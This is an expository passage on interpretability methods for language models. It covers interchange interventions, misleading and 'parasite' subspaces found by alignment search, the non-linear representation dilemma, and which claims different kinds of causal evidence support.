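In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a version of the search that also learns k. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four programs that always solve the task, so right answers alone could not distinguish them.

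| Intermediate variables | Best interchange accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base input is "Is $2 between $3 and $7?" and the source input is "Is $5 between $4 and $8?" The amount is above the lower bound in the source but not in the base. Under the first program, copying this variable's value from the source into the base should change the model's output to yes, because $2 is below the upper bound of $7.

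The two programs whose variables are yes-or-no predicates scored highest. Each score is the maximum over all the layers and tokens tested and over three training runs, which inflates the scores of all four programs. A low score doesn't prove that a variable is absent, since the model might store it in a way that a rotation cannot isolate.

The predicates also carried over to new prompts. A rotation learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", left the best accuracy at 0.83. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. Its accuracy reached 0.69, hardly more than the 0.66 from always guessing the most common answer, and fell to zero on all the transfer tests.

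This is good evidence that Alpaca's answer depends on two comparisons, but weaker evidence that the states themselves are two-valued. The model could instead store the amount minus the lower bound, a graded number, and later check only whether it is positive. Copying that number would change the answer in exactly the same cases as copying the predicate, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The learned subspaces took up 5 to 10 percent of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, or about 200 to 400, which is more than enough to hold more than one yes-or-no value. The predicate "is above the lower bound" may therefore be enough to predict the answers to these prompts, even if the activation vector holds more detailed information.

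### Misleading subspaces

A search that keeps whatever changes the output may find a route the network does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen. Suppose one unit is −1 for English text and 1 for French, but no later layer uses it. A second unit is 0 for all ordinary text, but raising it makes the network answer "French". An English base text then has the vector (−1, 0), and a French source text has (1, 0).

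| What the researcher copies | Result | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, 0) | none |
| Second unit | (−1, 0) | none |
| The direction halfway between them | (0, 1) | changes to "French" |

The halfway direction works because it turns a difference in the first unit into a change in the second. A researcher might conclude that this direction represents the text's language, although the network never uses it that way. The problem also affects subspaces with more dimensions.

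Wu and others replied in 2024 that a subspace can be correct even if part of it has no effect on later layers, because the direction in which a network stores a feature often differs from the direction from which later layers read it. The reply seems right, but it means that we cannot tell from a subspace's geometry alone whether the network uses it.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a related problem: the direction that changes the output can be one the network normally uses. They trained a search to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule, and Pythia-1b, the language model they used, does not follow it.

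In a simplified version, the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The number coordinate is −2 for both, because both are singular, and the verb becomes plural when this coordinate rises above 0. Copying along a rotated direction can raise the number coordinate by at most 1, to −1, so the verb stays singular. A map that can also stretch the space can add 1.5 to the number coordinate for each increase of 1 in the gender coordinate. Replacing "man" with "woman" then raises the number coordinate by 3, to 1, and the verb becomes plural. In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates was enough to produce a strong effect on new sentences.

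An intervention can seem to find a variable that the network doesn't rely on, whether the proposed program is implausible, like one in which gender controls English verbs, or plausible, like carrying in addition. To add 27 and 64, one carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. If a network stores this carry as a variable, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations failed to find a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible map found one. However, removing the two dimensions this map used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. The map could also use the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10.

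Later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop does not prove that the subspace is unused. To compare the intervention with the network's normal behavior, Sutter and colleagues also checked where ordinary prompts lie in the two dimensions. For subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the carry, the prompts lay in a region where the answer did not change, and only the intervention moved them into the regions that add or subtract 10.

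### Maps flexible enough to fit any program

Rotations and linear maps assume that a variable lies in a flat subspace, and the circles and curves in language models are a reason to consider other maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any program with any network.

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as strings of text do.
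2. Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The network has room for the program's variables in the order in which the program computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, a program could add three numbers a, b and c by computing D = a − c and then D + b + 2c. On (4, 5, 9), D is −5, and using this value of D in the run on (1, 2, 3) gives −5 + 2 + 6 = 3. Suppose the network never computes a − c. Its activation vector still identifies the input, by the second assumption, so a flexible enough map can compute a − c from it. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the network output 3. The map can send the altered state to that vector, so the map does the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

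The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a network's last layer may be unable to produce some outputs, but this seems rare in practice.

The experiments also tested networks that could not do the task, a case outside the fifth assumption. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. The program's variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent in language models with random weights. With a rotation, it was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task. In a small network for comparing two pairs of items, a flexible map scored over 80 percent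 before the network was trained.

One program, which copied the first item of the first pair, did not fit in practice. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every map tested, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too small. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Rotations may miss variables that a network stores along a curve, while very flexible maps may find variables that the network does not have. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A complex probe can also learn a task by itself, so researchers who trained probes had the same argument years earlier and never settled it.

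### Generalisation as a reply

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They are willing to say that a network implements a program whenever some map aligns the two, because such a map lets someone control the network in the program's terms. But they deny that every such alignment is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs, and an alignment that works only on the inputs used to find it doesn't help them do that.

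They illustrate this with a second way to compare two pairs. The first program computes whether the items in each pair match, then checks whether the two results agree. The alternative computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four items. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but one can define that predicate from its variables, since it is true exactly when the first predicate and the final answer have the same truth value. A map can therefore make the alternative look like the first program. The difference would show if the second pair were replaced with new items, such as arrows. A system that really compares each pair should succeed once it can tell whether two arrows match, whereas a system that can only be mapped onto the first program might not.

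The evidence so far supports the reply. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data. Wu and colleagues' alignments in Alpaca still worked on new prompts, while those in the model with random weights did not. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in something the map could have memorised.

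However, generalisation doesn't rule out parasite features. A model can also represent the gender of the subject in new sentences, so a map that ties gender to the verb could still work on them. Removing the subspace and checking where ordinary prompts lie are better protection against this error. Even without this error, the match between a program and a network need not be unique, since several alignments can exist between the same two systems (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026).

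### What a state does

An intervention can show that a state matters without showing what it does. If deleting part of a vector stops a network from adding correctly, that part might store a + b, store c, or keep the vector at a length that later layers can handle. Hu and colleagues distinguish *causal relevance*, which the deletion establishes, from *causal role*, the operation that the part performs. An interchange intervention gives better evidence of a role because the researcher predicts a particular wrong answer, such as 12, rather than just a change in the output.

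The effect of an intervention can overstate or understate how much a part matters. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once because the sudden change also disturbs other circuits, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components can partly make up for a deleted attention head, so the head can matter more than the deletion suggests.

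*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains which claims different kinds of evidence support, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new ways of evading refusal |
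| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The same change works on other requests |

The third kind of evidence concerns what would have happened in a single case. Joshi and colleagues consider claims of this kind largely unverifiable without controlled data.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing a role by predicting where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. For the first price program, copying "is above the lower bound" should not change the upper-bound comparison. So if the amount in the base is above the upper bound, the model should still say no, whatever the source contains. The test on "True" and "False" checks another such prediction, that the variable does not depend on the words of the answer.

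Some researchers require an explanation to trace a complete causal path from the input to the output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes this strict definition. The Alpaca study doesn't meet this standard, because it locates the results of the two comparisons without explaining how the model compares the digits of two prices.
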